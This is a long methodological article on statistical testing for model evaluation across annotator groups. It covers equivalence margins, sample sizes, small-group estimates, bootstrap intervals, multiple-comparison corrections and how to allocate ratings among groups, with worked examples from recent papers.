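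*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) reports a borderline case. It describes a small language model trained to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated this model's adjustments and those of a larger model, GPT-4o mini, for 30 requests on a five-point scale. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a standard error of 0.069.

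The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, which is within the margin of 0.25, so the models count as equivalent. The interval also excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 10% level. It is not significant at the 5% level, since the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.095 and the 95% interval runs from −0.020 to 0.250.

Stylianou and colleagues defended the margin by comparing it with a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44 points. Their margin is stricter, but the result only just meets it, and the test would fail if the standard error were 20% larger. That standard error is exactly what 330 independent pairs of ratings would give, so it does not account for listeners who consistently prefer one model.

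Here too, the one-sided test fits the purpose better. The point of the study was that a small, cheap model can do the job of a larger one, so the small model only has to be non-inferior. The lower end of its interval is 0.002, far above −0.25. The doubt about the standard error hardly affects this conclusion.

### A margin that depends on the result

A margin provides a fixed standard only if the result can't change it. Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2025), in *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation*, compared ways of training models that rank search results. They wanted to know whether expensive methods of choosing training examples are worth the cost, and their main table marks many pairs of models as statistically equivalent. But their appendix defines the margin as

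$$\theta = |\mu_2 - \mu_1| \cdot \epsilon$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two models' mean scores and $\epsilon$ is a percentage. The text gives 5% and the table's caption gives 1%.

This formula sets the margin at 5% of the difference between the two models' scores, so models with different scores can never pass the equivalence test. If the scores differ by 0.010, the margin is 0.0005, and the 90% interval is centred on 0.010, far outside it. If the difference shrinks to 0.001, the margin shrinks to 0.00005. More data don't help, because a narrower interval is still centred outside the margin.

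A percentage above 100% would be even worse. With $\epsilon$ at 200%, the margin is twice the observed difference, and the interval fits inside it only if the difference is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. Two models would then pass the equivalence test exactly when there is good evidence that they differ.

Since many pairs in the table did pass, the researchers must have used some other rule. A margin set as a percentage of the mean score, though a natural choice, doesn't fit either. The table marks one pair as equivalent with scores of 0.686 and 0.738, which differ by about 7%, and no test of this kind can show equivalence when the observed difference is larger than the margin. Readers therefore can't tell how large a difference counts as equivalent.

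### Choosing a margin in points of MAE

Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their main example, one training method was more complicated than the other, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't justify the extra work. They also warn against using the smallest difference the experiment can detect, which depends on the size of the experiment rather than on the practical decision.

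To choose an equivalence margin for MAE, a developer can start from the decisions that depend on the predictions. Suppose a filter hides every comment that it expects a user to rate 4 or higher. An MAE that is 0.05 higher could mean that one prediction in 20 is off by an extra point, or that every prediction is off by an extra 0.05. The first could expose users to many comments they wanted hidden, while the second would hardly change what they see. The developer can run the filter with each model on separate data to see how many decisions go wrong for a given difference in MAE. If the difference in MAE doesn't predict wrong decisions closely enough, it is better to test equivalence on the rate of wrong decisions.

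The equivalence margin should be a small part of the gap in error between the better model and a trivial baseline. Otherwise, a model could pass after losing most of the better model's advantage over that baseline. On the patient-centered communication data in the DEM-MoE study, the fine-tuned LLaMA's average error across racial groups was only about 0.035 points lower than that of always predicting the mean rating. With a margin of 0.05, a predictor that ignores both the text and the annotator could count as equivalent to LLaMA.

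The noise floor helps us judge how large a margin is. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, even a perfect model could improve on the average answer by only about 11 points out of 100, so a margin of 3 points would be about a quarter of the possible improvement.

The noise floor is a poor choice of margin. Even if people's own answers vary by half a point, a difference of 0.2 between two models can still matter, because that variation largely cancels out in a paired comparison while the average difference remains.

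Equivalence also doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. If model B is within 0.05 of model A, and C is within 0.05 of B, then C may be almost 0.10 worse than A. When a team replaces its model every few months, small losses can add up unnoticed unless it compares each new version with a fixed reference model.

### Margins for groups

The pooled difference between two models can be within the margin even when one predicts a small group's ratings much worse. Suppose a new model lowers the MAE by 0.02 for 90% of the ratings and raises it by 0.30 for the other 10%, which all come from one group. The pooled MAE rises by only 0.012, well within a margin of 0.05. Averaging also hid larger differences in Knopov and Shvai's main example, where the score was an average over five test sets. The two methods differed by 0.006 on average, but by 0.028 on one test set and by 0.012 in the opposite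 direction on another, both more than the margin of 0.01.

If the errors fall on particular groups, each group needs its own non-inferiority test. The claim that no group loses more than the margin needs no correction for the number of tests, just like the claim that a model beats every rival. A group with few annotators will often fail its test for lack of data, in which case the result is inconclusive and isn't evidence of harm.

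The developer shouldn't choose these margins alone. A wide margin benefits a company that wants to switch to a cheaper model, but it harms the people whose ratings that model predicts less accurately. People from the affected groups, or an organisation that represents them, can better judge how much extra error is tolerable, especially if they see examples of the wrong decisions it would cause. They should decide before anyone has seen the test results. Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing the interval along with the verdict, because any reader can then apply a stricter margin.

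### How many training runs equivalence needs

A claim about two training methods, rather than two finished models, has to allow for differences between training runs. Knopov and Shvai started from an experiment in which one of them had trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The average areas under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.702 and 0.708. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.032 to 0.043, which extended well beyond the margin of 0.01, so the experiment did not show that the methods were equally good. Even if they had been exactly equal, an experiment with two runs each would have had only about a 3% chance of showing that they were equal within that margin.

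For an 80% chance when the methods are truly equal, the number of runs per method is roughly

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17\,\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs. In this experiment $\tau$ was 0.008, which gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises it to 45. If the true difference is 0.0056, the value observed, even the original margin requires about 42.

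These numbers are rough, because $\tau$ can't be estimated well from two runs per method. Across the plausible values of $\tau$, the number of runs required ranges from 4 to several thousand. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tried this on a public collection of 1,000 small image models that differ only in their random seed. With pilots of five runs per method, the main experiments showed equivalence only 60–66% of the time instead of 80%, mostly because the pilots tended to underestimate the variation. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78–80%, but used about 1.5 times as many runs.

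Rare failures can also make two methods look equivalent when one of them fails more often. If one training run in 20 goes badly wrong, ten runs will include no failure 60% of the time.

For per-annotator MAE, the number of annotators is likely to be a harder constraint than the number of runs. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 0.01 between runs and 0.15 between annotators, a margin of 0.01 requires 18 runs per method but over 1,900 annotators. Here too, extra runs can't make up for having too few annotators.

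### Tolerances based on human annotators

Some tests compare a model with human annotators rather than with another model. The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether an LLM agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person did, minus a tolerance. The tolerance depends, for example, on whether the annotators are experts or crowd workers. This is a non-inferiority test, and it requires the same people to annotate every item.

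Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement, which 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw items with replacement, and draw at least three human annotations for each.
2. Make a second panel by replacing one human annotation per item with the LLM's.
3. Compute the agreement within each panel, normally with Krippendorff's alpha, and subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's.
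4. Add the tolerance, and repeat many times. The LLM passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

By default, the tolerance is a tenth of the humans' disagreement (one minus alpha), adjusted for the size of the panel. If human agreement is 0.80, agreement may fall by 0.02. If it is 0.27, as in the toxicity data, agreement may fall by 0.073, which is more than a quarter of its value. Unlike the margin in the ranking study, this tolerance doesn't depend on how well the LLM performs. But it is most lenient on subjective tasks, where people's perspectives differ most.

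Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs. The LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best of five methods for each combination. If the researchers chose the best method using the same items as the test, part of this increase is luck.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model predicts individual annotators, because the test rewards agreement with what annotators have in common. Omar and colleagues warn that an LLM can pass without being aligned with a smaller group, and they suggest running the test within each group to check for this. The bootstrap also has the same weakness as S2, because it draws annotations separately for each item.

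A human standard is also easy to meet on MAE. In the toy table at the start, using one annotator's rating to predict another's for the same item gives an average error of 1.33 points. The model had an MAE of 0.78, even though it predicted the same rating for everyone. Individual ratings are noisy, so a sensible estimate of the typical rating will usually predict a person's rating better than another person's rating does. For a model meant to capture individual differences, the average of other people's ratings is a much harder baseline to beat than a single annotator's rating.

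## Small groups and many comparisons

Testing each group separately requires enough data on each one, and combining attributes quickly produces groups with very little. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities define 2,592 intersectional groups. Evaluators usually score each group on its own data and drop or merge the groups that are too small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the data on all the groups to estimate each group's score.

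### Borrowing from related groups

Their main test used hospital records of diabetes patients. A model predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days, and the researchers measured how its performance varied with race, age and gender. One sample of 5,000 records included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only 6 were both Hispanic and over 80. Of the 32 combinations of attributes, 8 had fewer than 10 records and nearly half had fewer than 25.

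The method, structured regression, starts with each group's own score $Z_g$, such as its error rate. It describes the group by a list of features $\phi_g$, with one feature for each race, age band and gender, and one for each full combination. The estimate is a common baseline plus the coefficients of the group's features:

$$\hat\mu_g = \theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_g$$

The coefficient for "over 80" is estimated from every group of people over 80, so the estimate for the six Hispanic women also uses data on hundreds of other patients. The coefficient for their full combination of attributes lets the group differ from what the separate attributes would predict. More features can describe other relevant differences between groups, such as how often their members had been in hospital before.

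With so many coefficients, an ordinary regression could reproduce each group's own score exactly, noise included. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients. It minimizes

$$\sum_g \frac{(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_g - Z_g)^2}{\sigma_g^2} + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of the group's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, each group keeps its own score. With a very strong one, all groups get the same estimate. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to nine tenths of the data and checks it on the remaining tenth.

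If all other coefficients are held fixed, the lasso sets a group's departure from the baseline to zero when it is smaller than $\lambda\sigma_g^2/2$ and otherwise shrinks it by that amount. A group with a hundredth as much data as another therefore needs a departure a hundred times as large to have any effect.

To test the method, the researchers drew 20 samples of 5,000 records from a set of about 74,000 and compared the estimates with the groups' scores in the full data. Across six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate on average than scoring each group alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull scores toward a common mean, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. Structured regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower, which still contained the true value about as often as they should.

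### Ten people with 3,500 ratings

Most of the hospital patients had a single record, whereas annotators usually give many ratings each. Suppose that ten members of a group each rated all 350 conversations in DICES. With the illustrative variances from the crossed design (0.04 for annotators, 0.04 for items and 0.40 for the remainder), the standard error of the group's MAE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{10}+\frac{0.04}{350}+\frac{0.40}{3{,}500}} \approx 0.065$$

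Treating the 3,500 ratings as independent would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.48/3{,}500} = 0.012$. Nearly all of the true variance comes from the first term, which depends only on the number of raters, so doubling the raters would reduce the standard error to 0.047, while doubling the conversations would reduce it only to 0.064.

Herlihy and colleagues had the same problem with speech recognition. Their data had 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. They first analysed the snippets as if they were independent, then repeated the analysis with one average error per speaker, which made the intervals much wider. In the first analysis, race and gender appeared to have a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects (p below 0.001), but there was no good evidence of this in the second.

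Structured regression can work for per-annotator MAE with a few changes:

1. Average each annotator's absolute errors, or the paired differences between two models, so that each person contributes one value. Everyone then counts equally, however many items they rated.
2. Use each group's average as $Z_g$, and base its variance on the number of annotators.
3. Keep all of an annotator's data in the same part during cross-validation. Otherwise the regression can learn one person's peculiarities from some ratings and be rewarded for them on others, which makes the chosen penalty too weak.
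4. If the groups rated different items, add a feature for how difficult those items were, such as the model's average error on them for people outside the group.

This requires knowing who gave which rating. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often leave out persistent rater identifiers.

### When a group really is different

The method improves average accuracy but biases the estimates for unusual groups toward those of the other groups. In the speech data, it moved the highest error rate, for Black men, and the lowest, for white women, toward the mean. This effect was stronger in the analysis by speaker.

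Empirical Bayes shows the trade-off most simply. If the groups' true MAEs have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_g = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g-\mu)$$

Suppose the mean is 0.60, the standard deviation between groups is 0.05, and the group of ten raters has an observed MAE of 0.80.

| Standard error based on | Standard error | Weight on the group's own score | Estimate |
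|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and items | 0.065 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Ratings treated as independent | 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A standard error based on the number of ratings makes the group's score look so precise that the method hardly adjusts it. With the correct standard error, the estimate falls most of the way to the mean. This reduces its typical error from 0.065 to 0.027 if the group's true MAE is 0.62, but raises it to 0.13 if the true MAE is 0.80. In this example, the adjustment helps only when the group's true MAE is within about 0.10 points of the mean.

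Evaluations are often meant to find groups that the model predicts unusually badly, and the adjusted estimates will tend to understate the error for these groups. The published tests don't show how serious this is, because they average accuracy and interval coverage over groups. Intervals could contain the true value 95% of the time on average but less often for the most unusual groups. Publishing each group's unadjusted score and interval beside the adjusted estimate is therefore safest.

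### Intervals from a handful of people

The percentile bootstrap makes intervals for small groups too narrow for two reasons. First, it measures spread around the sample average, which is at least as close to the sampled values as the true average is, so with $K$ annotators the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$. Second, it ignores uncertainty in the spread itself. If a sample of ten people happens to be unusually alike, every resample will be drawn from those same ten people and will understate how much the group varies.

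The *t* distribution corrects for both problems when the annotators' averages are roughly normal. The table uses an approximation to compare the percentile bootstrap with a 95% *t* interval.

| Annotators | Bootstrap interval is narrower by | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 85% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 20 | 9% | 93% |
| 50 | 3% | 94% |

A simulation in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out analytical work, found very similar undercoverage. The percentile interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 independent cases and 92% with 15, the same values as the approximation gives. A *t* interval based on the number of cases contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

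For a group with $K$ annotators, the *t* interval for a model's gain is

$$\bar d \pm t_{K-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt K}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the annotators' average differences and $s$ is their standard deviation. For ten annotators, $t_{K-1}$ is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96. This interval applies to new annotators who rate the same items. If the claim also covers new items, the variance from items has to be added, although it is usually the smaller part in a small group.

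With very few annotators, $s$ is unreliable. To build intervals for small groups, Herlihy and colleagues estimated one standard deviation from all the groups and divided it by the square root of each group's size. In their hospital data, these intervals had close to the right coverage, while percentile bootstrap intervals within each group contained the true value much too rarely. This method assumes that all the groups are about equally variable, so the interval will be too narrow for a group that varies more than most.

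### The smallest difference a group can reveal

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses different tests for large and small groups. Both compare the share of a group that gets a favourable yes-or-no prediction with the share among everyone else. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions both inside and outside the group, the paper uses an ordinary test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which combines the counts with a prior, an initial assumption about which shares are plausible. Each test gives an interval for the difference between the shares, and the group counts as treated differently if the interval excludes zero.

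One group in the income data had only two people, and neither got the favourable prediction. The bootstrap interval for the difference was −0.204 to −0.192, although two people are too few to measure it that precisely. Because both had the same outcome, every resample of the group was identical, so the group added nothing to the interval's width.

The Bayesian interval, with a prior that treats all shares as equally plausible, was −0.190 to 0.488. Its width better reflects the lack of data, but it doesn't contain the observed difference of about −0.198 because the prior pulls the estimate so strongly. A prior based on the training data gave −0.240 to 0.014. With only two people in the group, the interval depends mostly on the prior, whereas for a group of 1,522 all the methods gave nearly the same interval.

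The choice of test also affected how many groups seemed to be treated differently. Over 20 random splits of the income data, the procedure found 1,159 differences when it used the normal test for almost every group, and 1,097 when it used that test only where counts were at least 20 or 30. The extra 62 are probably false alarms from small groups.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a small group's outcomes must be before the test can detect a disadvantage. If 30% of the population gets the unfavourable prediction, at least 6 people in a group of 10 must get it. If half the population does, at least 9 must. If 90% does, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even if all its members get the unfavourable prediction.

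These limits apply to yes-or-no outcomes. For MAE, the table below gives the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Annotators in the group | Gain of one model over another | Group's MAE compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The middle column uses the earlier standard deviation of 0.15 between annotators' gains. The last column assumes that each annotator rated 50 items and that everyone else forms a much larger group. With 50 items each, the annotators' MAEs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04+0.40/50} = 0.22$. This comparison is less sensitive because the differences between annotators don't cancel out. Even if each person rated an unlimited number of items, the values in the last column would fall only to about 0.18, 0.08 and 0.025.

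Racial groups in the jury learning study differed by at most 0.08 points. A test with ten annotators from a group would miss a difference of that size about four times out of five. A developer can calculate this chance before collecting data. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.05, ten annotators from a group won't be enough to test for it.

### Twenty-eight comparisons

Testing many groups or demographic axes creates a further problem, because each test has its own chance of a false positive. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* compares DEM-MoE with its rivals on about 28 combinations of dataset and demographic axis. If there were no true differences, 28 independent tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average, and at least one with a probability of

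$$1 - 0.95^{28} = 0.76$$

This overstates the risk for the DEM-MoE figure. First, the axes within a dataset use largely the same ratings, so their tests are not independent. If all the axes in a dataset always gave the same result, there would in effect be five tests, and the probability would be 23%. Second, a star requires DEM-MoE to beat the best of its five rivals, so false stars are mainly a concern where one rival matches DEM-MoE and the others are clearly worse.

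The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Sture Holm's 1979 method is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with 28 tests, compares the first with 0.05/28, the second with 0.05/27, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and only the results before that point are significant. With either method, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

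False discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so with a 5% limit, at most one significant result in 20 is false on average. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, compares the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with a threshold of $0.05k/m$. It finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related tests.

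Suppose that 28 tests give nine p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 | 0.0089 |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.0022 | 0.0107 |
| 7 | 0.0120 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 |
| 9 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0161 |

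The first three results are significant under Holm's method. The first seven are significant under false discovery control, including the sixth, whose p-value is above its own limit but which counts because a later result passes. Holm's method suits a paper that will present each significant result as a finding, while false discovery control suits a first search for groups to study further, where a few false positives do little harm.

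Both methods need accurate small p-values, which are hard to get from a bootstrap. In a two-sided test, a result passes a limit of 0.0018 only if no more than 8 of 10,000 resamples fall on the wrong side of zero. Rerunning the bootstrap would typically change that count by about three, so 100,000 resamples would be better. With ten annotators, however, a bootstrap p-value of 0.0018 corresponds to roughly 0.016 in a *t*-test, so a result could pass Holm's first limit when it shouldn't.

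Correction also makes real differences harder to detect. A test at the 0.0018 level needs about twice as many annotators as a test at the 0.05 level to have the same chance of detecting a given difference. Researchers can limit this loss of power by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Significant in one group only

A model's gain may be equally large for two groups but significant for only one of them. In this invented example, the gains have a standard deviation of 0.15 across annotators.

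| | Annotators | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 225 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Group 2 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.030 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Difference between the gains | | 0.01 | 0.032 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The gains are almost equal in the two groups, but only group 1's is significant because group 2 has too few annotators for a precise estimate. The last row shows an interaction test, which tests whether the gains differ. Its p-value is about 0.75, so there is no good evidence that the new model helps one group more than the other. The interval for the difference still includes values of several hundredths of a point in either direction.

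The standard error of 0.032 assumes that the groups are independent. If they rated the same items, a bootstrap can account for the dependence by using the same draw of items for both groups and subtracting one group's gain from the other's in each resample.

For more than two groups, an F-test can compare a regression in which every group has the same gain with one in which the gains vary. Herlihy and colleagues used F-tests to check whether speech recognition errors for a group such as Black women differ from what the separate effects of race and gender predict. They concluded that the analysis by speaker supported the separate effects, but they didn't rule out a combined effect.

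Testing whether a model's gain differs between groups (an interaction test) takes more data than testing the overall gain. With two equally large groups, the standard error of the difference between their gains is twice that of the overall gain. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gain therefore takes about four times as many annotators as detecting the overall gain itself. A claim that a model works equally well for both groups needs an equivalence test on the difference.

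### Noise inflates the largest gap

Many studies summarize fairness by the gap in MAE between the best and worst predicted groups. Noise makes this gap too large on average, because the highest MAE tends to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. If all groups had the same true MAE and each estimate had the standard error of 0.065 calculated for ten raters, the expected gap would be 0.07 points with two groups, 0.13 with four and 0.20 with ten.

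Bootstrapping the gap doesn't remove the bias, because each resample adds new noise to scores that already contain some, so the resampled gaps tend to be larger than the observed one. To test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers can shuffle the group labels among the annotators many times and recompute the largest gap each time. This works best when all the groups rated the same items.

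The variance of the groups' true MAEs can be estimated as the observed variance minus the average sampling variance. If these are 0.0060 and 0.0042, the difference is 0.0018, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.04. Researchers can also use half the annotators to find the best and worst groups and the other half to measure the gap between them. This estimate of the gap is less precise, but it isn't inflated by the choice of groups.

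*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) compares a new hate speech model's recall across demographic groups. Recall here is the share of posts rated toxic that the model also called toxic, counting only ratings by annotators from the group that a post was about. It was 0.70 for Black annotators, 0.57 for White, 0.55 for Latinx and 0.53 for Asian. The largest gap between groups was 0.17, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for two earlier methods.

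The dataset contains 621 ratings by Asian annotators of posts about Asian people and 700 by Latinx annotators of posts about Latinx people. The test set is a fifth of the posts, so it contains about 124 and 140 of these ratings. Even if all of them were toxic ratings and true recall were equal in all four groups, chance alone would produce an expected gap of at least 0.05. The higher recall for Black annotators is probably real, but the order of the other three groups could easily be chance. The reported uncertainty of 0.01 reflects variation across five training runs, so it doesn't show whether the reduction from 0.23 to 0.17 would hold with other annotators and posts.

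### Leaving groups out

Gupta and colleagues dropped Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people from this dataset because the combinations of annotator group and targeted group were extremely sparse. This is understandable for a model that learns separate parameters for each group, but leaving out small groups also tends to shrink the largest gap, because their scores are the noisiest. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should not improve merely because someone has dropped data, since this rewards developers for knowing less about the people they serve.

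They also criticize an approach that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit on the product is 0.01 and the performance measure runs from 0 to 1, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed the limit, even if the model is wrong about every member. In effect, the approach allows worse treatment of smaller groups.

Merging small groups keeps their ratings in the analysis but can hide a gain in one group and a loss in another. Merging neighbouring age bands is easier to justify than putting unrelated ethnic groups into "other", because the model's errors are more likely to be similar for people in neighbouring bands. Researchers should decide which groups to merge before seeing the errors.

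The third option is to report small groups with wide intervals. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven ways of adapting a chatbot to each user's sensitivity to toxic language all reduced the average error, by 28% to 47%. This error compares the toxicity score of the chatbot's response with that of the response the user preferred, so it does not measure how well ratings were predicted. One method that rewrites the user's prompt made results worse for people in the Mixed racial group, which the overall average would have hidden.

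Diaconescu and colleagues advise caution because the groups differ in size. The evaluation used 200 prompts and ran each method three times, which reduces randomness from the chatbot's responses but doesn't add users. A group that supplied 5% of the prompts would have only ten. The best of the seven methods also varied by group, but in a small group a method often ranks first by chance. The harm to the Mixed group is a reason to collect more data, but the rankings within groups are too uncertain to guide the choice of method.

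Reporting a small group's score is usually better than omitting it. With the standard deviation of 0.22 used above, a group of three annotators would have a margin of about ±0.25 points. An MAE of 0.70 with that margin rules out very little, but readers can see that the group was present and that the evidence is weak. Publishing scores for one or two people can compromise their privacy, so a minimum group size may still be necessary. Researchers should then name the groups below that minimum, give their combined size if this is safe, and keep their ratings in the pooled average.

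A weak result also leaves open who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimistic test and a pessimistic test. A model passes the optimistic test unless there is good evidence that it performs too badly for some group. It passes the pessimistic test only if there is good evidence that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose the highest acceptable MAE is 0.75 and a group of ten has an MAE of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.065. The one-sided margin is 0.11, so the model passes the optimistic test and fails the pessimistic one. Having little data can help a developer pass the optimistic test, whereas the pessimistic test gives the developer a reason to collect more.

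### Choosing whose ratings to collect

*Perspective-driven inference*, introduced in March 2026 by *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, directs human ratings to the groups for which an LLM is expected to be least accurate. It estimates each group's average rating by combining many LLM ratings with a small number of human ones:

1. Collect a first set of human ratings at random.
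2. Train a model to predict the LLM's squared error from annotators' demographic attributes.
3. Collect the next batch, choosing ratings with a higher probability where the predicted error is larger.
4. Update the error model after each batch until the budget runs out.
5. Use the human ratings to correct the LLM's estimates, giving less weight to ratings that had a higher chance of selection.

The last step prevents the uneven selection from biasing the estimates. The researchers tested the method on the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, with a budget of 200 human ratings, and compared it with choosing ratings at random.

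| | Politeness: random | Politeness: targeted | Offensiveness: random | Offensiveness: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error for people aged 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average error over three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The errors are for a group's average rating and are in percentage points. Targeting improved the estimates for people aged 50 and over, who were the hardest group for the LLM, but it increased the average error across the three age groups. The results are averages of only 20 trials, so the small improvement on offensiveness could be due to chance.

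The method doesn't always favour rare groups. Targeting raised the number of ratings from Black annotators from 28.8 to 34.3 on politeness, but lowered it from 9.0 to 6.8 on offensiveness. A rare group gets more ratings only if its predicted error is high. That error can be high because the LLM represents the group badly or because the group's members disagree with each other, so some of the extra ratings may go to groups that the LLM already represents as well as it can.

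Researchers comparing two models by per-annotator MAE should aim to recruit more people. The best way to divide them among the groups depends on which average matters. Suppose a budget covers 260 annotators from four groups, and gains have a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. A sample that follows the population has 200, 30, 20 and 10 people, while a balanced sample has 65 from each group.

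| | Population sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for the smallest group | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Standard error of the group-equal average | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Standard error of the population average | 0.009 | 0.015 |

The last figure for the balanced sample comes from weighting each group by its share of the population. Balancing makes the group-equal average much more precise and makes the population average less precise by a similar amount. It also means more work for people from small groups, and the March 2026 paper recommends telling them so and paying them for the extra work.
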